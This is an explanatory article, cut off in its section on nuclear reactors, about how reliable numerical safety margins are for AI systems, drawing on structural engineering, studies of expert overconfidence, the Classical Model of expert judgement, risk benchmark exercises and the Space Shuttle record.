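# How reliable are quantified safety margins for AI systems?

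## What is a safety margin for an AI system?

A safety margin is the gap between the estimated state of a system and the limit at which the system becomes unacceptably dangerous. Engineers have quantified such gaps since at least the nineteenth century, mostly for things that can break. A bridge, for example, has a margin if it can carry more than the heaviest traffic that will ever cross it. AI developers now use the same vocabulary, but the dangers that most concern them, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, have no natural unit of measurement. It is therefore less clear what a stated margin measures for an AI system than for a bridge.

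### Strength and load

Capacity is the most that a structure can bear before it fails, and load is what it has to bear in use. Capacity divided by load is the factor of safety. Hansson (2006), in *Safe Design*, gives the example of a bridge with a factor of 2, which its engineers calculate would hold twice the largest load it will carry in practice. Capacity minus load is a margin in the literal sense, measured in units such as tonnes or metres. Air traffic controllers use an additive margin of this kind when they keep aircraft a minimum distance apart.

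TU Delft's *Probabilistic Design*, a textbook for engineering students, lists the conditions under which either check works well: engineers know capacity and load precisely, neither changes, both are easy to measure, the design model is nearly perfect, or a failure would hardly matter. Few of these conditions hold for a large AI model.

Where conditions are less favourable, the factor has to cover whatever the calculation left out, and it is hard to say exactly what that includes. The US Code of Federal Regulations, under *Factor of safety* (2010), requires a factor of 1.5 on the prescribed limit loads of transport aeroplanes, which are roughly the largest loads that designers expect in service. Zipay, Modlin and Larsen, in *The Ultimate Factor of Safety for Aircraft and Spacecraft*, found no single origin for the number. The US Air Corps adopted it in the 1930s, as flight data accumulated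 and engineers noticed that aeroplanes built to about that factor were flying safely. These NASA engineers insist that the factor covers only loads beyond the limit, the bending that such loads cause, and parts that come out slightly thin, and not mistakes in the structural analysis. Yet Hansson, drawing on standard accounts of structural mechanics, says that safety factors are also meant to cover imperfect theory, unknown failure mechanisms and human error. If specialists disagree about this for aeroplanes, several people on one project may each count on the same reserve to cover their own doubts.

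A factor of safety is also not a probability. Acar, Kale and Haftka calculate in *Effects of Error, Variability, Testing and Safety Factors on Aircraft Safety* that a factor of 1.5 on its own is equivalent to a failure probability between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000. Aircraft makers supplement it with conservative choices at each stage of design.

### Counting the margin in standard deviations

To get from a ratio to a probability, engineers need to know how much capacity and load vary. The usual measure of spread is the standard deviation, roughly the typical distance between a single value and the average. If capacity and load vary independently, their combined standard deviation is the square root of the sum of their squared standard deviations. The margin is then:

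margin = (mean capacity − mean load) ÷ combined standard deviation

The University of British Columbia's *Slides on The Basic Reliability Problem* (2024) credit the formula to a 1969 paper by C. A. Cornell. Structural engineers call the result the reliability index.

Suppose a structure has a mean capacity of 100 and a mean load of 60, in the same unit. If the standard deviations are 8 for capacity and 6 for load, the combined standard deviation is 10, the square root of 8² + 6². The margin is 40 divided by 10, or 4 standard deviations. If the gap between capacity and load follows a normal distribution, the chance that load exceeds capacity is about 3 in 100,000. In the table, both means stay fixed and only the spread changes.

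| Combined standard deviation | Factor of safety | Margin in standard deviations | Failure probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 1.67 | 5 | about 3 in 10 million |
| 10 | 1.67 | 4 | about 3 in 100,000 |
| 13.3 | 1.67 | 3 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 20 | 1.67 | 2 | about 2 in 100 |

An engineer who believes the spread is 10 when it is really 20 has the right means and the right factor of safety, but underestimates the failure probability by a factor of about 700. This far from the average, a difference of about half a standard deviation changes the failure probability by a factor of ten. The conversion table in Duke University's *Limit State, Reliability Index, and Safety Factors* (2026) lists a probability of 1 in 100,000 at 4.26 standard deviations and 1 in a million at 4.75.

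The bell curve is an assumption, and often a poorly supported one. *Annex C*, guidance from the Joint Committee on Structural Safety (JCSS), warns that results can be very sensitive to the tail of the distribution, the region of rare and extreme values. Hansson notes that materials tests often produce too little data to distinguish between two candidate distributions that agree in the middle but differ greatly in the tails. Without any assumption about the distribution's shape, a margin of 4 standard deviations guarantees only that the failure probability is at most 1 in 17, by Cantelli's inequality.

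### What "margin" means for AI

People who write about AI safety use "safety margin" to mean at least three different things, and readers often have to work out which from context.

One kind of safety margin is the gap between a model's measured capability and a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which a developer has said that stronger safeguards are necessary. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Google sets each at the minimum set of capabilities a model would need to cause severe harm along some foreseeable path, such as assisting a cyberattack. The model's ability corresponds to the load on a bridge, and the threshold to the bridge's capacity. A bridge engineer can subtract one from the other because both are in the same unit, but Google's testers judge the distance from test results, expert assessments and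 other information. Google acknowledges that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis.

A margin can also be how far a failure probability lies below a target. Failure probability is the chance of a defined harmful event per use, per hour or per year. For example, a system with an estimated failure probability of 1 in 10 million per hour has a tenfold margin against a target of 1 in a million per hour, provided that the estimate is right. The best-known target is civil aviation's, which is about one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, explain that this rate comes from requiring catastrophic failures to be so unlikely that none is expected in the entire operational life of all aeroplanes of a type. For self-driving cars, they consider a target of one death per billion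 miles, about ten times better than human drivers in the United States, but argue that the public would want something 100 or even 1,000 times better.

In its remaining sense, a margin is a reserve, extra distance added in case the estimate is wrong. The encyclopedia entry *Safety Factors* traces an example from food regulation to 1954, when Arnold Lehman and Garth Fitzhugh, two toxicologists at the US Food and Drug Administration, proposed dividing a dose that did no harm to laboratory animals by 100 to get an acceptable daily intake for people. The usual explanation today is that the 100 combines a factor of 10 for the difference between animals and humans with another factor of 10 for differences among humans. Google also keeps a reserve by setting "alert thresholds" to warn that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. It may move the thresholds or test more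 often if progress speeds up and the "safety buffer" becomes too thin. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also uses "safety margin" in this sense.

The gap is the basic notion, and a reserve is the smallest gap that someone will accept. A system can have one kind of margin without another. For example, a model can score far below a threshold even though nobody has estimated the chance that it will cause harm, and a very low estimate of failure probability may include no reserve for errors in the estimate.

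### Chance, ignorance and confidence

The spread in the margin formula can mix two kinds of uncertainty, chance variation and ignorance. Chance variation includes differences between batches of steel, or a language model refusing a request on one attempt and complying on the next. As JCSS draws the distinction, more data or better methods can reduce ignorance, but chance variation stays the same unless engineers alter the thing itself, for instance by choosing another grade of steel.

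Ignorance is probably the larger part of the uncertainty about AI models' capabilities. A tester who runs the same test a thousand times will know the model's average score very well, but not whether a more determined user with better tools and more computing power could get the model to do more. Google concedes that, for misuse, other people may put significantly more effort into drawing out dangerous capabilities than it puts into assessing them, and that its evaluations therefore have to be conservative.

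Some kinds of ignorance may not be expressible as a probability. Decision theorists speak of "risk" when the probabilities are known, as at a roulette table, and of "uncertainty" when they are unknown or only vaguely known. Hansson thinks almost every real engineering decision is made under uncertainty. For example, drivers have responded to better brakes by driving faster or braking later, and he doubts that designers can meaningfully quantify such reactions to a new design. Doorn and Hansson (2011), in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, conclude that engineers need both probabilistic analysis, to set priorities and compare safety measures, and safety factors, for dangers whose probability nobody can sensibly estimate.

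A probability inside a claim is also different from confidence in the claim. "This system will fail less than once in a billion hours" contains a probability, but an assessor can be more or less confident that the sentence is true. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) want assessors to give both judgments: how safe the system is and how confident they are in that assessment. An assessor who is 95% confident should expect to be wrong one time in twenty.

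Doubt about the claim can easily swamp the figure inside it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, imagine a report that puts the chance of some catastrophe at one in a billion. Strictly, that is the chance of catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. With X for the catastrophe and A for "the argument is sound", the overall probability is:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

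Suppose the argument has only a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and that if it is flawed, the catastrophe has only a one in a thousand chance of happening. The last term is then one in a million, a thousand times the figure in the report, so almost all of the estimated risk comes from the possibility of a mistake. The correction matters only for very small probabilities. If the report had put the risk at 10%, the same doubts would have barely changed the estimate.

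### Safety cases, calibration and track records

A number alone gives a regulator little to examine, so developers of critical systems usually put it inside a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a hierarchy in which a top claim, for example that an autopilot will not pitch the aeroplane down without a command, is supported by narrower claims. These are supported by evidence such as measurements, test results or observations of how engineers built the system. The intended use matters because, as Bloomfield and Rushby point out, the hazards lie in the surroundings in which a system operates. This is why the US aviation authority certifies aeroplanes, engines and propellers but never software by itself. A general-purpose AI model has no fixed surroundings, which makes a safety case for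 it much harder to write.

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. An estimator who gives 90% intervals is well calibrated if about 90% of them contain the true value, and overconfident if fewer do. Researchers have documented overconfidence among experts in many fields. It makes a safety margin look larger than it is. Suppose the engineer in the example above gives 90% intervals that contain the true value only 60% of the time. If the errors follow a bell curve, their real spread is nearly twice the stated one. The margin is then about 2 standard deviations instead of 4, and the failure probability is about 2 in 100 instead of 3 in 100,000.

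A track record is the history of a system's operation, or of an estimator's past estimates, against which others can check a new claim. The aircraft factor of 1.5 is trusted because it has one. AI developers have much less to go on. According to *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, an essay by a former ExxonMobil engineer for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), people who estimate the chance of a catastrophe in older industries can normally draw on years or decades of failure records and a close understanding of how their plants work, while the leading AI companies have benchmarks, which are standard tests of ability. In one of the essay's examples, NASA will accept at most a 1 in 270 chance of killing the crew on a single mission, but the record of crewed launches shows that the actual failure rate is closer to 1 in 100.

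On this account, a quantified margin is reliable to the extent that it meets two conditions. The people who state it must have estimated their uncertainty honestly, allowing for ignorance and for mistakes in their own argument. There must also be past outcomes to check it against, whether from the same system, from systems enough like it, or from the same people's earlier estimates. In the older branches of engineering, outcomes help to keep estimates honest because overconfident people eventually learn that they were wrong. When an AI model is a few months old and the harm in question has never happened, overconfident estimators may never see an outcome that would lead them to widen their next interval.

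## How overconfident are experts and engineers about uncertain quantities?

When people give a range that they are 90% sure contains an unknown number, the range typically contains it only about half the time. Experts do little better than novices on average, though a few groups do much better. Almost all of this evidence comes from questions whose answers people could look up or wait for, so it is an imperfect guide to rare accidents, where the answer may never be known.

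### How researchers measure calibration

Researchers can measure calibration from intervals or from probabilities. To use intervals, they ask an expert for a low and a high value for each of many quantities, then calculate the hit rate, which is how often the true value falls between the two. It takes many questions to tell whether someone is overconfident, because even a perfectly calibrated expert should miss with one 90% interval in ten. An expert could also score exactly 90% by giving nine absurdly wide intervals and one that is certain to miss, so researchers usually look at the width of the intervals as well.

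To measure overconfidence using probabilities, researchers ask people how likely various statements are to be true. They then take all the statements given, say, a 90% chance and count how many are true. A common summary is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. Lower is better, and someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. A forecaster who says 90% every time and is right 57% of the time scores 0.57 × 0.1² + 0.43 × 0.9², or about 0.35, which is worse than answering 50% every time.

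### Engineers, experts and novices

A well-known test of engineers' judgement, reported by Hynes and Vanmarcke in 1976, involved only seven geotechnical engineers, who specialise in soil and foundations. Each predicted the height at which an embankment would fail and gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the true height. None of the seven ranges contained it.

If the engineers had been well calibrated and their errors unrelated, the chance of seven misses would have been 1 in 128. But their errors were probably related, because they were all judging the same embankment. Gregory Baecher, a geotechnical engineer, explains in *2021 Terzaghi Lecture* (2023) that biased measurements and small samples cause errors that do not show up as scatter in soil data and do not average out. Engineers who judge their uncertainty by the scatter will all miss these errors. The embankment study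 is therefore better evidence that a whole group can be overconfident at once than it is of how overconfident engineers usually are. Christian (2004) concluded in *Geotechnical Engineering Reliability* that geotechnical experts estimate average trends well but underestimate the uncertainty.

Much more data comes from Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands, where the mathematician Roger Cooke and his colleagues built a database of expert judgements. By 2008 it held about 67,000 judgements by 521 experts on 45 panels (Cooke and Goossens, 2008, *TU Delft expert judgment data base*). The experts were advising clients on subjects such as nuclear accidents, dams, volcanoes and space debris. Most panels also answered questions from their own fields whose true answers were known or became known later.

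Lin and Bier (2008), in *A study of expert overconfidence*, analysed roughly five thousand 90% intervals from this collection. They call overconfidence one of the most common problems in expert judgement, but they found that its extent differed significantly between studies, experts and questions. A single correction factor would therefore be wrong for many experts.

Knowing more about a subject improves people's estimates but does little to improve their calibration. In *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008) asked 92 students at the University of California, San Diego, and 43 information technology (IT) professionals 40 questions. Half the questions were about the university and half about the IT industry, so each group was expert on one half and novice on the other. Everyone gave 90% intervals and knew that about four of their 40 intervals should miss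 the true value.

On questions about percentages, the experts' intervals contained the true value 44% of the time and the novices' 41%, a difference that was not statistically significant. On questions about quantities, such as the number of undergraduates, the figures were 43% and 36%. For the percentages, the experts' intervals were centred closer to the true value but were also narrower, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. McKenzie and colleagues asked 136 other students to guess how often the experts' intervals had contained the true value on these questions, and the students expected about 75%, so people who rely on an expert's range probably trust it too much.

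Professionals answering questions from their own line of work have done about as badly as people answering questions about their own university. McKenzie and colleagues cite a study in which people in advertising, petroleum and money management gave 90% and 95% intervals that contained the true value 40% to 60% of the time. In another, experts and novices predicted exchange rates a day and a week ahead, and both groups' intervals contained the true value 40% to 56% of the time.

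Officials who deal with wars and alliances are also overconfident. For *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman collected 63,130 judgements from 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. Each estimated how likely each of 30 to 40 statements was to be true, for example that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Of the statements that officials considered 90% likely, 57% were true, as were 32% of those they considered 10% likely. The average Brier score was 0.28, and 68% of the officials would have scored better by answering 50% to everything. Statements they rated as more likely were true more often, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit of this knowledge. Friedman calculates that 96% of them would have improved their scores by being less certain in every answer.

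These were quick answers to a survey, and Friedman treats them as a measure of intuition. Results can be quite different for assessments that analysts write as part of their job. He cites a study of 1,514 forecasts in which Canadian intelligence analysts working on the Middle East were systematically underconfident. In another study, of 199 American intelligence judgements about nuclear proliferation, the analysts were quite overconfident at first and improved over time.

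### What improves calibration

Measured overconfidence depends heavily on how the question is worded. A researcher can ask for an 80% interval directly, or ask separately for a value that the truth has a 10% chance of falling below and one that it has a 10% chance of exceeding. The two requests are logically equivalent, but *The case for overconfidence is overstated*, an essay Mandelkern co-wrote, cites a study in which people's 80% intervals contained the truth 39% of the time when they gave a range and 57% of the time when they gave two separate points.

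The essay also defends narrow intervals. In ordinary conversation, people would rather hear that a dinner guest will arrive at about 5:30 than between 5 and 8, even if the wider range is safer. On this view, people who give narrow ranges are trading accuracy for usefulness and may have a fair idea of how little they know. One reader objected that this does not explain why people fail to widen their ranges when asked for a 90% range. The defence may be right about people's motives, but it does not help an engineer who has to use the range in a safety calculation.

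Another approach lets experts choose their own confidence level. They give a lower limit, an upper limit and a best guess, then say how sure they are that the range contains the truth. A study quoted in *How To Survey Confidence* found that when experts were questioned in these four steps, 68% of their 80% intervals contained the truth. Changing only the order of the questions seems to do little. Experiments in *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* found no effect on calibration from asking for the best guess last.

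The best-calibrated group that McKenzie and colleagues describe were professional auditors who estimated account balances in financial statements. Their 98% intervals contained the true value 93% of the time. The researchers had given them detailed training in probability and let them revise their answers, so it is hard to know how much their experience as auditors helped.

Training and teamwork can help over longer periods too. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) analysed 494,552 forecasts of world events that 2,860 volunteers made over three years. Overall, the volunteers were overconfident by only 3%. An hour of training halved overconfidence over the following year, and training combined with online teams reduced it to 1%. Friedman got a smaller improvement with much less effort. A random subset of his officials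 spent about two minutes reading that earlier participants had been overconfident, and their average Brier score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the other officials. Both scores are worse than the 0.25 an official would have got by answering 50% every time.

These gains may not hold for rare disasters. The volunteers forecast events whose outcomes were soon known, so they could learn from their mistakes. Their remaining overconfidence was most noticeable in their most confident forecasts, and a claim that a system is extremely safe is a very confident forecast. Moore and colleagues also note that in earlier experiments, including one with 22 one-hour test sessions, the benefits of training faded with time and carried over poorly to other tasks.

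### Weighting experts by their answers to test questions

Cooke's solution, the Classical Model, is to test the experts and give the better ones more influence. For every quantity, each expert gives three values, which they think the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These values divide the possibilities into four ranges, which should contain the truth 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. For some of the quantities, called "seed" questions, the analysts know the answer or soon will, but the experts do not.

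An expert's calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated person would do at least as badly by chance. If there are N seed questions, and a share s of the true values falls in a range that should contain a share p, the analysts calculate:

2N × the sum, over the four ranges, of s × ln(s ÷ p)

They then compare the result with a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom, a standard curve for testing whether counts fit expectations. Suppose an expert answers 20 seed questions and five true values fall in each of the four ranges. The expert's 90% intervals then contain 10 of the 20 true values, which is the usual hit rate. The formula gives about 20.4, which corresponds to a calibration score of about 0.0001. An expert whose four ranges contained one, nine, nine and one true values would get a perfect score of 1.

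Experts also receive an information score, which is higher when their distributions are narrower. An expert's weight is the product of the calibration and information scores, or zero if the calibration score is below a cut-off. Calibration scores vary much more than information scores, so an expert cannot easily make up for poor calibration with narrow distributions.

Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, examined 33 later studies that used the method and found that the best expert's calibration score was typically about 890,000 times the worst expert's. In 26 of the 33 panels, the best expert's answers were statistically compatible with good calibration. Some of those experts were probably lucky, since each panel answered only 7 to 17 seed questions and the researchers picked the best performer afterwards. Lin and Wang (2008),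 in *Expert Overconfidence in Probability Interval Estimations*, however, found that calibration varied less between experts than between questions or through chance, so screening people with seed questions may achieve little.

Colson and Cooke set the weights using 80% of the seed questions and tested them on the rest. On a measure that multiplies calibration by information, the weighted combination beat a simple average of the experts' distributions in 26 of the 33 studies. The advantage came from its narrower distributions, which were about twice as informative. On calibration alone, it scored only about 75% as well as the simple average. This is a drawback when calculating a safety margin, because a narrower and less well-calibrated distribution tends to make the margin look larger.

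Analysts can also create overconfidence by combining experts' answers carelessly. Suppose one expert gives a range of 10 to 20 and another gives 80 to 90. Averaging their bounds produces a range of 45 to 55, which both experts consider very unlikely. Averaging their probability distributions instead gives weight to both original ranges. In the 33 studies, averaging the bounds and medians produced distributions that failed a standard calibration test 18 times.

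Agreement among experts is not much reassurance either. In *Wisdom or Madness*, Cooke (2025) found that how much experts agreed did not predict how well their panel performed, across 40 panels with 698 experts and 10,189 forecasts.

Weighting that works on seed questions may not work on the questions analysts need experts to answer. Colson and Cooke acknowledge that analysts rarely get to observe the quantities they needed experts to estimate. Cooke argues that someone who is well calibrated on some questions from a field will probably be well calibrated on others from it. His critics Bolger and Rowe reply that seed questions mostly measure skill at expressing probabilities, and that there is no reason to think this skill carries over.

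### Judging the risk of rare accidents

In *Forecasts or fortune-telling*, Rae and Alexander (2017) cover the dispute between Cooke and his critics. They also ask the more basic question of why anyone would expect an expert to estimate the risk of a major accident better than a lay person. Experts may have seen more past cases, but major accidents are too rare for those cases to help much in predicting the next one. Some people may have a general talent for forecasting, but they can only be identified by their past performance, and rare events provide too little of it.

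Rae and Alexander find it plausible that experts are better at understanding causes, but only for "well understood local causal mechanisms", such as how a structure bends under a load or how a fire spreads. The advantage is greatest when a few physical laws from one field determine the outcome, and smallest when it is unclear what the model needs to include. For example, experts should have a greater advantage in predicting how carbon dioxide will affect global temperature than in predicting how governments will respond.

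Experience does not help, because people learn from practice only if they find out how they did. According to Rae and Alexander, the failure rates that standards require of safety-critical systems are too low for anyone to demonstrate, even at the least demanding level. Engineers who say a system meets its target may therefore spend an entire career without learning whether they were right. Rae and Alexander conclude that such statements are really endorsements of the design and the process that produced it, even when experts express them as probabilities.

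They do recommend asking several experts and averaging the answers. If two experts estimate 80 and 120 and the truth is 110, their errors are 30 and 10, but the average of their estimates is off by only 10. If both are too low, say 80 and 100, the average is off by 20, the same error you would get on average by picking one of them at random. Averaging therefore offsets errors in different directions but not an error that all the experts share. Rae and Alexander found no evidence that more complicated ways of processing expert opinions, such as fuzzy logic or neural networks, make risk estimates more accurate, and they worry that these methods make people more confident in the results anyway.

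Cooke's results are a partial exception, since his weights beat simple averaging on most panels. But those panels were tested on questions with known answers, and nobody has shown a similar gain for the probability of a rare accident. Rae and Alexander argue mostly that evidence is missing, so nobody knows how accurate experts' estimates of such risks are. Their argument doesn't show that the estimates are wrong. The same is true for estimates of the chance that an AI model will cause a catastrophe.

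### What overconfidence does to a margin

The less often an expert's intervals contain the true value, the more overconfidence inflates the safety margin. In a normal distribution, a 90% interval extends 1.645 standard deviations on each side of the average, while a 50% interval extends only 0.674. If an expert's 90% intervals contain the true value only half the time, the true standard deviation is therefore 1.645 ÷ 0.674, or about 2.4 times the stated one. A stated margin of 4 standard deviations becomes about 1.6, and the failure probability rises from about 3 in 100,000 to about 5 in 100, or roughly 1,600 times higher.

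The table applies the same calculation to other hit rates, always starting from a stated margin of 4.

| Who gave the intervals | Stated confidence | Hit rate | True spread ÷ stated spread | Corrected margin | Failure probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perfectly calibrated experts | 90% | 90% | 1 | 4 | about 3 in 100,000 |
| Auditors with training | 98% | 93% | 1.3 | 3.1 | about 9 in 10,000 |
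| Experts questioned in four steps | 80% | 68% | 1.3 | 3.1 | about 9 in 10,000 |
| People giving two separate bounds | 80% | 57% | 1.6 | 2.5 | about 7 in 1,000 |
| People in a typical study | 90% | 50% | 2.4 | 1.6 | about 5 in 100 |
| IT professionals and students, on percentages in their own field | 90% | 44% | 2.8 | 1.4 | about 8 in 100 |

Even the auditors, who were among the best-calibrated experts on record, would have underestimated the failure probability by a factor of about 30. Calibration that psychologists consider good may therefore be far too poor to support a claim about very rare failures.

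The correction is smaller if only part of the spread comes from judgement. In the earlier example, the structure's capacity had a standard deviation of 8 and the load had one of 6. If engineers had measured the capacity properly and an overconfident expert had guessed only the load, the true spread of the load would be about 14.6 and the combined spread about 16.7. The margin would fall from 4 to 2.4, and the failure probability would be about 8 in 1,000. For an AI model's dangerous capabilities, a large part of the spread is likely to come from judgement.

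The normal distribution probably understates the risk of failure as well. Cooke found that experts' percentage errors are "fat-tailed", meaning that huge errors occur so often that the average error never stabilizes. A perfect hit rate on 90% intervals would not rule this out, because it shows how often an expert misses but not by how much. If an expert's 90% intervals contained the true value exactly 90% of the time, but the errors followed Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a common fat-tailed curve, the failure probability at a stated margin of 4 would be about 5 in 1,000.

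Multiplying every expert's stated spread by 2.4 to correct for overconfidence would make the auditors' ranges nearly twice as wide as they needed to be and still leave those of the IT professionals and students too narrow. In comments quoted in *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50% subjective probability ranges* (2025), Jon Baron, a psychologist who studies judgement, doubts that any mathematical method would reliably fix overconfidence, which he describes as a psychological problem. He says some changes in how people make their estimates might help a lot.

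## How have numerical risk estimates fared in established engineering fields?

Risk analysts seem to be better at ranking dangers than at putting numbers on them. When several teams analyse the same plant, they can agree on which accident is least likely and still give probabilities that differ by a factor of thousands. Estimates for new or rarely used systems have often been too optimistic when compared with actual outcomes. Estimates in commercial aviation have been much better, but the industry has advantages that few others share.

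### How analysts build an estimate

Major accidents are too rare for analysts to estimate their frequency by counting them, so analysts break each one down into smaller events whose frequency they can look up or guess. A fault tree starts from the accident and works backwards to the combinations of faults that could cause it. An event tree starts from a first fault, such as a broken pipe, and works forwards, branching wherever a safety measure could succeed or fail.

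Suppose a cooling pipe breaks once in 1,000 years. Each of two backup pumps fails to start one time in 100, and the operator fails to open an emergency valve one time in 10. If an accident requires all four failures and they are independent, analysts multiply the numbers and get one accident in 100 million years. Someone could check every input and still have no way to check the result.

The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that the pumps fail independently. If one pump failure in 20 has a cause that disables both pumps, such as a flood or a repeated maintenance mistake, both will fail about 6 times in 10,000 instead of once, which makes the accident about six times as likely.

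A numerical risk estimate requires judgement at every step. Analysts must decide which faults to include, which failure data fit a particular pump, and how often a tired operator makes mistakes. Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues (2002), in *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments*, distinguish uncertainty about the input numbers from uncertainty about the model's form and completeness. They could measure only the uncertainty about the inputs.

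### Different teams, same plant

Their report describes the ASSURANCE project, in which seven European teams analysed the same ammonia storage plant between 1998 and 2001. The teams had the same documents, visited the site and could question its staff. One team judged likelihood by counting the safety barriers that would have to fail, and the other six calculated frequencies. The table gives the lowest and highest of these frequencies for some of the accidents.

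| Accident | Lowest estimate | Highest estimate | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Truck loading arm breaks or disconnects | once in 6.7 million years | once in 480 years | 14,000 |
| Truck tank ruptures | once in 670 million years | once in 210,000 years | 3,100 |
| Ship loading arm breaks or disconnects | once in 77,000 years | once in 125 years | 615 |
| Refrigerated tank ruptures | once in 100 million years | once in 1 million years | 100 |
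| Pressurised tank ruptures | once in 2.5 million years | once in 77,000 years | 33 |
| Ten-inch pipe ruptures | once in 1.3 million years | once in 220,000 years | 6 |

Nobody knows the true frequencies, but if two estimates differ by a factor of 14,000, at least one is wrong by a factor of about 120 or more.

Many of the causes were mundane. For one pipeline, one team analysed a 10-metre section and another analysed a 1,000-metre section. For another pipe, one team assumed five hours of use a year while the rest assumed it was always in use. Some teams took different numbers from the same database.

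The teams' rankings of the accidents by likelihood were much closer. Lauridsen and colleagues report that the six teams fully agreed on the least likely accident and nearly agreed on the most likely ones. All the teams that calculated the overall risk found that it exceeded a standard limit, partly because the organisers had invented a dense population around the plant. The spread in the estimates did not affect that conclusion, but it would have mattered a great deal to a town planner deciding how far from the plant people could live. One team estimated that people might die up to 570 metres away if a pressurised tank ruptured, while another estimated 3,800 metres.

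The European Commission's Joint Research Centre had already found similar problems. *Insights from the benchmark exercises and impact on methodological development* (Poucet, 1991) summarises four of its exercises, including one on human error. *Issues in Benchmarking Human Reliability Analysis Methods* (Boring, Hendrickson and colleagues, 2008) describes the human error exercise in detail. Fifteen teams estimated how often staff at a German nuclear plant would make certain mistakes.

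For routine testing and maintenance, the organisers narrowed the task over three rounds. In the first, the teams divided the work so differently that nobody could compare their answers. In the second, they all analysed the same two errors, mainly using the same two methods. In the third, they received a complete description of one error and only had to estimate its probability. The spread of estimates shrank but was still considerable, partly because teams using the same method looked up different entries in the method's tables. Across the exercise, estimates often differed by several orders of magnitude even after the organisers had removed differences in modelling.

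Boring and colleagues point out that the teams' answers were compared as single numbers, so some of the conflicting estimates might have agreed within their margins of error. However, an earlier exercise on the reliability of technical systems suggests that the margins would have been too narrow. Lauridsen and colleagues report that its teams gave error ranges significantly narrower than the spread between their estimates. Teams with formal methods can evidently be overconfident in the same way as individual experts.

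### The Space Shuttle

Benchmark exercises show only how far analysts disagree with each other, but risk estimates for the Space Shuttle can also be compared with its flight record. Two of its 135 flights, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, ended in the loss of the vehicle and its crew, a rate of about one in 68.

*Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, the physicist Richard Feynman's appendix to the official report on the Challenger accident, found that NASA's working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. Two Shuttles were lost in 135 flights. The chance of at least that many losses would have been about 39% at the engineers' figure and about one in a million at the managers'. Feynman questioned people after the accident, so hindsight may have made some of the engineers more pessimistic.

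A count of past rocket failures turned out to be a far better guide to the Shuttle's risk than NASA managers' judgement. A range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 launches of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 more reasonable for a mature design, and perhaps a little under 1 in 100 with special care. Each Shuttle had two such rockets, so the risk per flight would be twice as high. NASA officials replied that those rockets had carried no crew and that for a crewed vehicle the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman wondered whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

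Estimates for the main engines alone varied almost as much. NASA's managers put the chance of an engine failure ending the mission at 1 in 100,000, the manufacturer's engineers at 1 in 10,000, NASA's own engineers at 1 in 300, and an independent consultant at 1 or 2 in 100. No main engine destroyed a Shuttle in 135 flights. Any of the three lower estimates would make that result likely, but even a risk of 1 in 100 per flight would give it about a 26% chance. The flight record therefore can't show which engine estimate was right, although it did settle the disagreement about the whole vehicle.

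NASA's managers also misused the idea of a safety factor. On an earlier flight, hot gas had eroded a rubber seal in one of the boosters a third of the way through its radius. In an experiment, a seal had failed only when cut one full radius deep, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. But the designers had not expected the seals to erode at all. Feynman compared this with a new bridge in which a beam cracks a third of the way through under its normal load, and which has no safety factor even though it is still standing. NASA had a formula for predicting the erosion, but some of the measurements used to derive it were twice what the formula predicted.

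NASA later recalculated the risk of past Space Shuttle flights using what it had learned since. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) found that the risk hardly fell during the first 25 flights, because nobody had dealt with its main causes. It fell sharply only after major events, such as the two accidents, exposed those causes. NASA put the chance of losing the crew at roughly 1 in 10 for the early flights and 1 in 90 for the last ones. Formal risk analyses from the early 1990s, well after the Challenger accident, had still produced probabilities many times lower than the recalculated ones.

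The retrospective estimate of 1 in 10 per flight may be too high, since at that rate the chance of the 24 successful flights before Challenger would have been only about 8%. John Shannon, the Shuttle's programme manager, said in an interview reposted by collectSPACE that there was "no way to know at the time" what the real risk was. He is probably right about the exact figure, but the track record of rockets was enough to rule out a risk of 1 in 100,000.

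### Nuclear reactors

Reactors have a longer record than the Shuttle, but people disagree about how to interpret it. The US government's 1975 Reactor Safety Study estimated the chance of a core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year (one reactor operating for one year). The world's power reactors have now accumulated roughly 20,000 reactor-years, so at that rate about one core should have melted. Five have melted, one at Three Mile Island in 1979, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima Daiichi in 2011. That is about 1 in 4,000 per reactor-year, five times the study's estimate.

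Defenders of the estimate can count three accidents instead of five reactors, because a single tsunami caused all three meltdowns at Fukushima. If the study's rate were right, there would be about an 8% chance of three or more independent accidents, but only about a 0.4% chance of five or more. Defenders can also leave out Chernobyl, a Soviet design unlike the two American plants in the study. Critics can add partial meltdowns in early reactors, such as the one at Fermi 1 near Detroit in 1966.

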